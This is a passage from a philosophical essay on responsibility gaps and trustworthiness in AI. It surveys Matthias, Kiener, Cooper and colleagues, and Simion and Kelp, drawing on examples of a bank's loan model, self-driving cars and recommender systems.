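Matthias anticipates the objection in his footnotes. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but regards this as separate from responsibility for what a lift does on a given day. He adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. Using a risky machine can also be the right choice. He describes software that looks for lung cancer. Its designers made it err towards false alarms, since missing a cancer is worse, so some healthy patients will receive a terrifying diagnosis. It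 is hard to say what the designers should have done differently. Having an experienced pathologist check every result would solve the problem, but the software is meant for places without one.

The objection therefore closes much of the gap. Anyone who took an unreasonable risk is responsible for the resulting harm, however unpredictable the machine was. Harm from reasonable risks remains, but it existed long before learning machines, since careful surgeons also lose patients. Sparrow replies that accidents with no one responsible are tolerable as exceptions, but that a weapon is unacceptable if such accidents are typical of it by nature. Whether a lender's mistaken refusals are such exceptions depends on how carefully the lender chose its risks, which people have to find out case by case.

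### Whether the gap is an older problem

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, and so rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of technology. After a harm involving a machine, people can still ask questions, demand apologies, expect changes and withdraw their trust.

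Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace such disagreements to an older one, which began with a 1962 paper by the philosopher Peter Strawson. On the older view, facts about a person, such as what they knew and controlled, determine whether they are responsible, and other people's reactions should follow those facts. Strawson held that the practice of holding one another responsible, with its resentment and gratitude, comes first and determines who is responsible. Matthias's premise about control and knowledge presupposes the older view. Oimann and Tollon found no author who believes in the gap and shares Strawson's view, which helps explain why the two sides rarely persuade each other.

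A defender of the gap can reply that a whole society's practice may be mistaken. If most people began to hold young children responsible, to use Oimann and Tollon's example, it would be absurd to conclude that the children really were responsible. Followers of Strawson usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting. But to decide whether resentment towards Sparrow's officer is fitting, they would have to ask whether the officer could have prevented the killings, which is close to asking whether the officer had control. Because our practices are flexible, people can always find someone to hold responsible, but they may be treating that person unfairly.

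Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the supposed responsibility gap reduces to one of two familiar problems, depending on what kind of agency one thinks AI has. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a harm that nobody can tell who is responsible. The other, which arises if we stop looking for individuals, is whether a group as a whole can be responsible.

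One way to test this is to consider a case involving only one person. Suppose an inventor builds and trains a robot dog alone and lets it run around her flat, where it learns to gallop and injures a visiting child. If she took every reasonable precaution, Matthias's question of whether she is responsible is still open, so the problem doesn't reduce entirely to the number of people involved. But hardly anyone makes learned systems this way. When a bank, a software provider and several data suppliers are involved, Llorca Albareda is probably right that the number of people causes more trouble than the learning does.

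### How organisations make the gap

In 1996, eight years before Matthias's paper, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from having to answer for harm done with computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) revised the list for learned systems in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They argue that the barriers come from how companies produce software, how institutions adopt it, and the political and economic conditions in which the industry has thrived, and that they are not necessarily inherent in software.

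Several teams work on the bank's model. One decides what the model should predict and chooses the data. Another picks the type of model. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they chose, and another team monitors how it performs in use. Parts of the model may also come from outside the bank, because small companies often adapt a large company's general-purpose model. If the bakery owner complains, each group can blame another. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the source of such a harm as a technical challenge that people can meet.

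Programmers have long excused bugs as if they were natural hazards, and machine-learning systems make this excuse more believable. Every useful model makes mistakes, and developers distrust one that appears perfect because it has probably memorised its training data. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can describe each missed cancer as one of the expected 6% of errors. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug instead of admitting that they were negligent.

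People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likens to blaming the bullet in a shooting. More subtly, some blame mathematics. After ProPublica reported on the bias in COMPAS scores, the company behind them, Northpointe, replied that different measures of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one on which its program showed no bias. Developers may also blame chance. For example, changing only the order of the training examples can noticeably change how well a model detects tumours, but someone still decided which version to release. Companies sometimes scapegoat the user instead, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot.

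Ownership without liability means companies assert strong rights over their software and data but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. They may also refuse to let independent auditors examine a system because it is a trade secret.

Matthias and Cooper and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from error rates. Matthias notes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, a particular lift may not, and he concludes that nobody controls the errors. Cooper and colleagues argue that an error rate results from human decisions about what to model, which data to use and when to stop improving the system, and that the people who made those decisions should answer even for errors within the expected margin. Their account fits the bank better, since someone there chose to refuse every applicant above 0.20 and knew roughly how many good borrowers that would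 turn away.

The barriers to accountability can also weaken. Because debugging tools have improved, some errors that programmers once called inevitable are now seen as signs of sloppy work. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed discrimination by learned models as a bug or an unavoidable result of statistics, but many set out to correct it.

This diagnosis explains why nobody comes forward when somebody is at fault. It does not cover the careful inventor, so it cannot fully replace Matthias's. In practice, though, the two kinds of case are hard to tell apart, because a careless company would also say "nobody could have predicted this", as a careful one truthfully could. A forum should therefore doubt any claim that no one is responsible until it has examined what people decided and what they knew. Matthias may well agree by now, since The Irish Times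 (2023) reports his view that the gap will not close unless someone takes on large technology firms, such as Apple and Google, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### The lorry driver

Matthias's argument also assumes that careful people are not responsible for the harm they cause. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener challenges this with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) develops the case into a "Lorry Driver Paradox", three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

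1. The driver is not responsible for the child's death, because he was not at fault.
2. He owes the child's parents an apology.
3. Nobody owes an apology for something they are not responsible for.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener would give up the claim that the driver is not responsible. Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting people. Kiener calls this answerability strict because it does not depend on fault, so the driver remains answerable even if he did everything the obligation required.

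Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today but didn't has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. Likewise, the driver must still respond to his reasons for protecting pedestrians after the accident. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show contempt for the parents and add to their injury. The next best thing he can do is acknowledge his part, tell them how he was driving and assure them that he takes their loss seriously. Kiener thinks the driver owes them this even if they already know the facts.

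Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but admits the argument is not conclusive. The view also conflicts with the accounts of answerability that most philosophers accept. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement he made.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener then applies the idea to a self-driving car. Carol wrote the software, which speeds the car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan owns the car and has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither Carol nor Dan was at fault. But both are answerable for the crash, because they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard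 against crashes.

Adding more people does not reduce anyone's answerability, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that they have to divide. Someone who contributed little may have a weaker obligation to answer, and victims may have good reason to go to others first, but that person is still answerable. People who contributed nothing are not. For example, suppose a car crashes, and a faulty backup system would have crashed it anyway but never switched on. The backup system's designer does not have to answer for this crash.

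The list for a real car would also include testers, interface designers, safety consultants, regulators and executives. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. This is also a problem, because a victim cannot question everyone, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener's other proposal could help here. He argues that taking responsibility is what philosophers call a normative power, meaning that people can use it to change what they owe each other simply by saying so, as they sometimes can by making a promise. Someone involved in developing or using an AI system can declare themselves answerable for the harm it does, and they then owe the victims an explanation.

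He rejects a bolder version from the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens, who would have military commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Blame implies fault, and a careful commander who volunteers for blame is still not at fault. An obligation to answer is different because people often take on obligations voluntarily. Like a promise, it gives the person it is owed to some control, since the victim can insist on an answer or let the matter go. But someone with no part in the harm cannot take on this obligation, and victims might find the attempt insulting. If the harm is severe and no one else can meaningfully answer for it, someone who was involved may even have a duty to take on the obligation.

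Kiener first offered this power as a way to create responsibility where there was none, and the strongest objection was that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. With strict answerability, he can reply that the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others. By stepping forward, the volunteer allows the victim to turn to one person without treating anyone unjustly.

This neatly solves the problem of selection, but only if someone volunteers. If a hundred engineers are all answerable, each may wait for another to volunteer. Kiener's own suggestion that organisations could make answerability a condition of certain jobs is more dependable, because the victim would know whom to ask, and the role would be assigned before anyone had a reason to avoid it.

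Another difficulty is that responsibility is abundant partly because the theory requires so little of each person. Matthias could agree that Carol and Dan both owe the victims some honest words and still say that nobody is to blame. Kiener replies that anyone who still sees a gap must explain what blame would add once people reliably answer for harm, and he allows for blame if their answers reveal a fault. His reply is persuasive for the crash but less so for Sparrow's soldiers, whose families would hardly be content to hear that everyone had done their best. Blaming a faultless officer would not help the families either, so the case supports Sparrow's view that armies shouldn't use such a weapon.

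### An answer without the reason

Kiener insists that answering for a harm does not require a detailed explanation of it. When everyone knows that the driver was careful, it may be enough for him to say he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. On this view, people could answer even for harms caused by inscrutable systems. Carol, for example, could answer for the crash without knowing what went on inside her software.

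The driver's answer works because the parents mainly want to know whether he was careless, and he can tell them. The bakery owner, though, wants to know whether the refusal was right. The bank could likewise tell her that it tested the model carefully, expected some mistakes and is sorry if her refusal was one of them, but that answer is premature while the bank can still reverse the decision. By Gardner's reasoning, if the bank cannot give her the reason for her score, it owes her the next best thing, which is a fresh decision by an employee who can defend it.

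Accident victims also want to know whether the same thing will happen again. If Carol never finds out why the software misread the fog, she cannot promise that it won't misread fog again. She could make the car slow down whenever its sensors detect fog. She could then give an honest assurance, but the car would be less useful. Many developers would be reluctant to accept that tradeoff, but a victim can reasonably ask them to.

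### Who is to blame and who must pay

A paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, separates two questions about harm from AI systems: who is to blame, and who must compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer implies the other. For example, Dan's car might skid and hit a cyclist, leaving her unable to work for three months.

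| Question | What people need to find out | Do they need to look inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Who must compensate the cyclist? | That the car hit her, what she lost, and who has to pay under the rules | No, if the rules make the manufacturer or owner pay regardless of fault |
| How should Carol's employer and Dan share the cost? | How much the software and the tyres each contributed | Usually not, since engineers can simulate the drive with other tyres or a lower speed |
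| Is Dan to blame? | What he knew about the tyres, and whether he ignored a warning | No |
| Is Carol to blame? | Whether she tested the software in patchy fog, what she found and what she did about it | Sometimes |

Under strict liability, the cyclist can receive compensation even if nobody ever understands the software. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for harm to which many people contribute, because it moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. Carol's employer might then owe the full amount even though Carol did nothing wrong. If Carol had instead skipped the fog tests to meet a deadline, she would be to blame, but her employer would probably still pay.

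Most of the evidence about Carol is in test logs and emails. The inside of the model matters mainly if she claims that no test could have revealed the problem. Another engineer might then examine the network and find that a competent inspection would have shown how it reacts to gaps in fog. If no inspection could have shown this, nobody can blame her for not doing one. Opacity would then excuse her, and developers would have a reason to prefer models nobody can inspect, unless they also had to justify using such a model in a car.

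Compensation can also end an inquiry too early. If the insurer pays the cyclist promptly, she may never ask about the fog tests, and other cars will keep using the same software.

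## Trustworthiness without human qualities

People who ride in those other cars would like to know whether the software deserves their trust before it fails. Governments want to know the same thing when they call for "trustworthy AI". The European Commission asked a group of experts what the phrase should mean, and the group published its guidelines in 2019. A think tank's policy brief, cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, quotes the Commission as wanting AI to be "human-centric", or "developed in a way that puts people at the centre". The guidelines hold that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, and should meet seven requirements:

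- people can oversee the system and still make their own choices
- it is safe and technically sound
- it respects privacy and handles data properly
- it is transparent
- it treats different groups fairly
- it is good for society and the environment
- someone is accountable for it and its results

The bank could check its loan model against this list. The model might meet the criterion for oversight, since a manager can overrule a refusal, but have more trouble meeting the one for transparency.

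Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, find two faults with lists of requirements for trustworthy AI. The first is that the lists don't include reasons for their items. If one list includes explainability but not transparency, and another does the reverse, nobody can tell which is right without knowing what makes a system trustworthy. A list may also fit only the familiar systems its authors had in mind, so people who apply it to an unusual system may trust that system when they shouldn't. The second fault is that a system could meet every requirement and still be merely reliable, whereas most philosophers think trust involves more than reliance.

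### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Katherine Hawley illustrated the difference between trusting people and merely relying on them with a colleague, John, who brings too much lunch to work. He brings extra sandwiches every day, and you get used to eating them. If he brings none one day, you will be hungry and disappointed, but he has not betrayed you, because he never agreed to feed you. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Hawley's variation, in which you and John enjoy eating together, he describes the next day's lunch, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing, you can reasonably expect an apology.

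In *Trustworthy AI*, a later reply to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) use John's sandwiches to separate two kinds of expectation. Expecting someone to do something can mean predicting that they will, as you did with the sandwiches, or thinking that they ought to. Reliance needs only the prediction. The bakery owner may predict that the bank will refuse her, because it refuses most bakeries, and still think that it ought to judge her file fairly. If it doesn't, she has grounds for complaint, which a failed prediction alone would not give her.

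Distrust likewise involves more than not relying on something. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* points out that we don't rely on a table to tell the time, but it would be odd to say that we distrust it.

Trust also means leaving someone unsupervised to some extent. If you secretly follow a colleague's car to check that they drive straight home, you don't trust them to do so. Similarly, a bank that has an employee redo each of a model's decisions doesn't trust the model, and its applicants may be better off as a result. Accountability can therefore work without trust, because a forum that can question and check an actor doesn't have to assume it will behave well.

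### Accounts modelled on people

Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out Annette Baier's influential answer, which is goodwill. On her view, trustworthy people do what you count on them to do because they care about you or about what you have entrusted to them. The entry describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They can rely on him, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

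Goodwill explains what is missing in that case, but it seems too much to require of everyone we trust. People trust strangers without assuming the strangers care about them. The bakery owner could trust a loan officer who disliked her if the officer was conscientious.

Nancy Potter considers trustworthiness a virtue. In her view, a trustworthy person's character lets others count on them to look after what they are given, with neither too little care nor too much. Karen Jones objects that two people may count on you to do incompatible things. You then have to be untrustworthy to one of them, she argues, but morality can't require anyone to show a vice.

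Hawley's own account leaves out motives. On this account, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments by taking them on carefully and keeping them diligently. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample about a sailor whose ship has sunk. The rescuers are committed to saving officers first, but the officers are fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggle in the water. The sailor trusts the rescuers to ignore their commitment and feels betrayed when they keep it.

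Simion and Kelp think the accounts based on goodwill and virtue depend too much on human psychology. They argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer would not change if we learned that the car had no will or character. Hawley's account seems easier to extend to machines, because a machine's design could be treated as its commitments, but it also allows something to be trustworthy by having no commitments at all. A self-driving car with no commitment to drive anyone anywhere would then be more trustworthy than one that usually got its passengers to their destination.

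### Reliable but never trustworthy

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that trust is a human matter and concludes that AI cannot be trustworthy. Ryan divides trusting someone to do something into five parts:

1. You are confident that they will do it.
2. You believe they are competent to do it.
3. You are vulnerable to what they do.
4. You may feel betrayed if they fail.
5. You expect them to act out of goodwill, or out of a commitment to their relationship with you.

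A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three conditions. Ryan thinks the last two exclude AI, because software isn't moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and nobody can hold it responsible for letting them down. Some theorists define trust as only a calculation that someone will probably deliver, whatever their motive. AI can satisfy that definition, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust.

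Ryan discusses a story by Tavani about a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. The passenger's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. The passenger feels let down, but Tavani admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no choice. Ryan takes this to mean that the passenger's trust was misplaced.

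Ryan also worries that calling software trustworthy draws attention away from the people who made it. If a car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to say that the software broke the passenger's trust. Ryan would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and ask whether companies and their staff are trustworthy.

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Al argues that trust helps people cope with depending on each other because the people they trust respond to it. A friend, for example, may keep your secret partly because you trusted them with it. By contrast, Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* points out that trusting YouTube's algorithm won't make it recommend better videos. Al thinks animals and institutions can respond to trust, and so can be trusted,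 but narrow AI, built for particular tasks, cannot.

Both arguments apply to the bank's loan model, which has no input for the owner's trust. They apply less clearly to a chatbot, because its answer may change if you tell it that you are counting on it. But those words may affect the answer only as any other words would. Ryan's point about responsibility still applies, since on the usual view a chatbot has nothing to lose if it fails you.

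Little would be lost under Ryan's proposal if people only need to know when to rely on a system. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024) argues that this is all they need, and that a system which communicates its reliability lets people rely on it to the right degree. In *Keep trusting!* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues defend the notion of trustworthy AI, but agree that an account concerned only with evidence of performance can hardly distinguish trustworthy systems from reliable ones. Simion and Kelp try to draw that distinction without attributing a psychology to machines.

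### Obligations that come from functions

The account begins with people. Someone is maximally trustworthy to do a thing if and only if they have a maximally strong disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it. The closer they come to that maximum, the more trustworthy they are. When Ann says that George is trustworthy, without naming a task, her statement is true if he comes close enough on all the relevant obligations. The context of the conversation determines which obligations are relevant and how close is close enough. If she calls him a trustworthy babysitter, she means tasks such as watching and feeding the children. Patients and a hospital's owners may have different tasks in mind when they call the same doctor trustworthy.

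To apply this to AI, Simion and Kelp need to show that machines can have obligations. They point out that a heart has the function of pumping blood, so there is a way it ought to work, and it malfunctions if it beats at the wrong rate. The heart doesn't need a mind for this to be true. Artefacts can also have functions, which are of two kinds.

- A **design function** is what the designers intended the thing to do. It need not involve any success, and the Museum of Failed Inventions is full of objects that never did what their designers intended.
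- An **etiological function** comes from the history of a kind of thing. Earlier things of that kind did something useful, and this helps explain why such things still exist. Knives have the function of cutting because past knives cut, people benefited, and people went on making them.

Each function sets norms for how the object ought to work. If these norms conflict, the etiological ones override the others, because reliably fulfilling its function matters most in a functional object. An AI system is trustworthy to do something to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations to do it that come from these functions.

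Simion and Kelp test the idea that a machine's commitments come from its design by comparing two systems for diagnosing cancer. One recognises ordinary tumours, while the other's design leaves it unable to recognise even the simplest ones. Both work exactly as designed, so the idea implies that they keep their commitments equally well and are equally trustworthy, which is absurd.

A follower of Hawley might reply that my system has further commitments because of the kind of system it is, just as people take on commitments by becoming doctors or parents. Those commitments can come from the history of cancer diagnostic systems, though not from a design, since only particular systems have designs. Hospitals still use cancer diagnostic systems because earlier ones found tumours, so mine ought to find them too, whatever its designers intended. Because it can't, it is less trustworthy than yours.

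This account handles the case well, but only for systems with predecessors. The first cancer diagnostic system had no history to override its design. If its designers had made it unable to recognise simple tumours, the account would have given no grounds for faulting it when it missed them. Language models raise the same difficulty, because people keep finding new uses for them. When a bank first asks a chatbot to summarise loan files, it is unclear whether the relevant history is that of chatbots, of summarising software or of the clerks who used to do the job.

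### Which systems owe an explanation

Simion and Kelp say an item belongs on the lists for a given type of system if the system needs it to meet the obligations that its functions create. They think a credit scorer plausibly owes people explanations, because someone whose mortgage application failed needs to know why to improve their score. Many diagnostic systems may owe patients much less explanation, because explanations are meant to produce understanding, and a layperson will understand little of a complicated diagnosis however much anyone explains.

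The bakery owner would welcome the first verdict, but it doesn't clearly follow from the account. Lenders use credit scorers mainly to predict defaults, and they might keep using them even if no applicant learned anything from a refusal. To establish that explaining is one of a scorer's functions, Simion and Kelp would have to show that explanations helped keep such systems in use, perhaps because customers avoided lenders that gave none. That could be true in one country and false in another. They also describe only a need for recourse, whereas the owner wants to challenge the refusal.

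Their conclusion about diagnosis is too hasty, because patients can benefit from an explanation without following every step. Kathryn, whose hospital stopped her painkillers, faced a risk score rather than a diagnosis, but she needed no training in statistics to see that her dogs' prescriptions did not belong in her record. A faithful explanation that included the number of prescriptions would have given her a place to start looking for the error.

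### A recommender that keeps people watching

The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup, commenting on Simion and Kelp's account, raise the case of recommendation software such as YouTube's. This software is designed to keep people watching, and it may do this partly by recommending conspiracy theories. It does what its designers intended, and platforms keep using it because it works. It therefore seems highly trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account.

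Carter presents this as a dilemma. One could say that trustworthiness depends only on functions that involve representing the world accurately, as a cancer diagnostic system's does. That would exclude the recommender, but it would also exclude AlphaCode, which writes useful computer programs and which we might want to call trustworthy. If practical functions count too, the recommender is no longer excluded.

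Nyrup adds the case of a credit-scoring model that is accurate overall but biased. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom belong to a minority, and must choose between two models.

| | Correct for the other 9,500 | Correct for the 500 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| Model B | 88% | 80% | 87.6% |

A bank that cares only about overall accuracy will choose model A. Bias against a small group can arise even from complete and accurate records, because a model may gain accuracy on most people by treating the group's different pattern as noise. If credit-scoring models stay in use because they are accurate overall, then overall accuracy is their function, and model A fulfils it better than model B.

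Nyrup considers whether Simion and Kelp could count avoiding such harms among a system's functions. Many designers intend this, but some don't. Suppose one recommender is designed to hold people's attention and to reduce polarisation, but reduces polarisation only slightly. Another is designed only to hold attention and does so perfectly. The first fails at one of its functions and the other at none, so the first would be less trustworthy because its designers had tried to do some good. Fairness could instead count as a function because fair systems survive through people's preference for them, but that would favour any system that convinced people it was fair, whether or not it was.

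### The trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, not at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. Likewise, a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member, however horrible the killings are. On their account, moral norms determine whether people should use or change a recommender, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

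This is a convincing account of how people use the word. The boss can correctly call the gang member trustworthy, but it does not follow that anyone else should trust him. The reply also weakens Nyrup's example of the two recommenders, because the one that reduces polarisation slightly is at least somewhat trustworthy at that task, while the other is not trustworthy at it at all.

But people who ask for trustworthy AI are rarely in the boss's position. A viewer wants the recommender to suggest videos worth watching and doesn't care whether it is good at keeping her watching. Kelp and Simion can tell her that it is not trustworthy at what she wants, but the phrase "trustworthy recommender" would suggest that it is.

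The reply also weakens Simion and Kelp's explanation of why properties such as fairness appear on lists of what makes AI trustworthy. If moral wrongs count only when avoiding them is part of a system's function, fairness may not belong on the list for a credit scorer. Simion and Kelp answer the recommender case but not this one. By the same reasoning, they would have to say that model A is trustworthy at predicting defaults but that the bank may be wrong to use it. That position is consistent, but an applicant from the minority would learn nothing useful from being told that the model was trustworthy.

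### Obligations that come from a role

Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but derives those obligations from the norms that should govern the system's role in a social practice, such as diagnosis or lending. He calls this view modest anthropocentrism. On this view, AI systems that take over parts of human jobs also take over some of the obligations, and they don't need consciousness or moral responsibility to do so.

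AI systems do not inherit every obligation of the people whose work they take over, because people can change the practice around them. For example, patients need to understand a diagnosis well enough to consent to treatment. Doctors who still understand the case can explain it, so the system does not have to. But the system has an obligation to explain if doctors have handed it so much of their thinking that they no longer can.

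Nyrup's account applies well to the bakery, where part of the loan officer's role was to listen to the owner's point about the roadworks. The model can't do that, but it need not make lending worse if an employee can still read a file and judge the point. If the bank has dismissed everyone who knew how, it has given the model a role that the model cannot fill. The account therefore gives a better reason for expecting explanations in lending than the survival of credit scorers does.

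| Source of the obligations | System designed to miss simple tumours | Recommender that spreads conspiracy theories | Accurate but biased credit scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design alone | Trustworthy | Trustworthy | Trustworthy, unless the design requires fairness |
| Functions (Simion and Kelp) | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy at keeping people watching | Trustworthy at predicting defaults |
| Role in a practice (Nyrup) | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy, if recommending should serve viewers | Untrustworthy, if lending should be fair |

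The conditions in the last row are the weak point. Kelp and Simion object that a recommender's social function may just be to find watchable videos, which it does. Nyrup recognises that practices can serve unjust ends, and suggests defining a social practice as one that benefits everyone or lets people hold each other accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender might then not belong to a social practice at all, and so would have no obligations. This is a good objection to the definition, but Nyrup could avoid it by saying directly that a practice ought to be fair to the people it affects. He would then need a moral theory to say what fairness requires.

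Their other objection is less convincing. They say that factory robots also do work people used to do, and that applying moral norms to them would be implausible. But the norms of a practice can be quite modest. If the joints a welder made had to hold, it is not strange to say that the joints a robot makes have to hold too.

### Whether a function can create an obligation

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations, and also that obligations are the right basis for trustworthiness. If one device has an obligation to navigate and another navigates equally well without one, Choi thinks the second is at least as trustworthy, and perhaps more so, since it does more than it has to.

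Kelp and Simion compare two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker every week. Parents may prefer that nursery, but the stickers do not make it more trustworthy. If it served more fruit instead, parents might think it more trustworthy, but only because nurseries ought to feed children well.

The example of John's sandwiches would have made a better answer. Suppose the bank's chatbot, meant to tell customers about opening hours, turns out to be good at spotting fraud, and the bank starts to rely on this. If the chatbot loses the ability after an update, the bank will be disappointed, but it will have no more grounds for complaint than you had when John came without sandwiches. Kelp and Simion are right that the chatbot was reliable at spotting fraud without being trustworthy at it.

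Choi's second objection is stronger. Choi imagines a bioengineer who creates a woman whose whole mind is set on navigating vehicles, and who has survived because she is good at it. She has the equivalent of both kinds of function but no obligation to navigate, so Choi asks why a navigation device should have one. Choi considers several answers, including Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must protect their own existence, and finds that each either fails or is one Simion and Kelp cannot use.

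They reply that a thing's function requires it to work only in normal conditions. For example, a navigation device that nobody installs in a car breaks no obligation by failing to guide anyone. This is true but doesn't answer Choi, because the engineered woman could be in a car in normal conditions and still have no obligation to give anyone directions.

A better reply would be that a device, unlike a person, can't decide what to do with its life, so we can judge it by its function, and it has no interests that could conflict with that standard. But then its "obligation" means only that it is supposed to work in a certain way. The colleague who discussed tomorrow's lunch with you owed you more than that, because you could expect an apology if they let you down.

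Kelp and Simion's account of betrayal has the same gap. They argue that if being betrayed means that someone fails to do what you could rightly expect of them, AI can betray us, because there are norms for how it should work. But people also say that their knees have betrayed them, without expecting an apology. Simion and Kelp's account does go beyond reliability, because it includes a standard that does not depend on the designers' intentions. It is still closer to Ryan's reliable AI than to trust between people.

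### Trusting the people around the machine

Song (2024), in *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI*, responds to the search for a less human-centred account as part of the debate with Simion and Kelp. She keeps Baier's requirement of goodwill but applies it to the network around a system, including its designers, the companies that use it and the institutions that regulate it. On her account, we can and should trust the network if the parts capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable. Ryan similarly holds that people can trust a company such as eBay while merely relying on its software, but he denies that the software becomes trustworthy by belonging to a trustworthy company.

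One of Kelp and Simion's replies is that people ordinarily talk of trusting machines. You trust your own well-maintained car and distrust your neighbour's wreck, and on Song's view you would be mistaken about your own attitudes. This shows that people use the word "trust" for machines, but not that it means the same thing as when you trust a friend.

They also argue that we need a definition of trustworthiness that current AI can meet. AI is much better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers, and patients who don't trust it may refuse its help. That is a good reason to show patients how well the system performs, but not to think it has the quality they are looking for. A patient who learned that philosophers had chosen their definition to encourage her trust might trust the system less.

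Another reply, that networks cannot betray us if AI cannot, is weak because networks contain people who make commitments. An airline passenger, for example, can reasonably resent the airline for bad service without blaming any particular employee.

Their strongest reply is that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. On Song's account, members of that group should trust the network. The objection is also a problem for Kelp and Simion, who do not count injustice against a recommender's trustworthiness. They could say that moral norms apply to networks because networks include people, but then the bakery owner has more reason to ask about the bank than about its model. She would need to ask about more than the staff's intentions and the model's accuracy, because kind, careful staff could use model A for years without noticing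 whom it was turning away, unless someone compared its results for different groups.

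## Relying on test results when no explanation is available

The bank can compare a model's results for different groups without understanding the model, using only a list of scores and a record of who repaid. If such records can expose an unfair model, they may also show that a model works well, and some philosophers think this can be enough to justify relying on it. The bank would then tell the bakery owner that it cannot explain the 0.31 but can show how often the model has been right.

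### Believing a result without following the steps

Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism. In the version Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a novice and an expert bird-watcher who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, although the expert could not describe the mental steps that led to it.

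Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations and call it computational reliabilism. They hold that even when a simulation has far more steps than anyone could check, researchers may believe its results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck.

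Goldman requires only that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is based on. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers model the same thing in different ways and see whether the results agree. Two very different simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing, though one had 5 to 10% more of the population affected.
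- **History.** The techniques used to build the simulation have a record of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts judge the assumptions and say what range of results to expect. On its own, this is weak evidence.

Some items on this list are unavailable for the bank's model. Engineers can verify that the training program runs correctly, but they have no written specification to compare with the rule the model learned. Robustness is easier to test. If ten equally accurate models split six to four over the bakery, as in the earlier example, the refusal is not robust.

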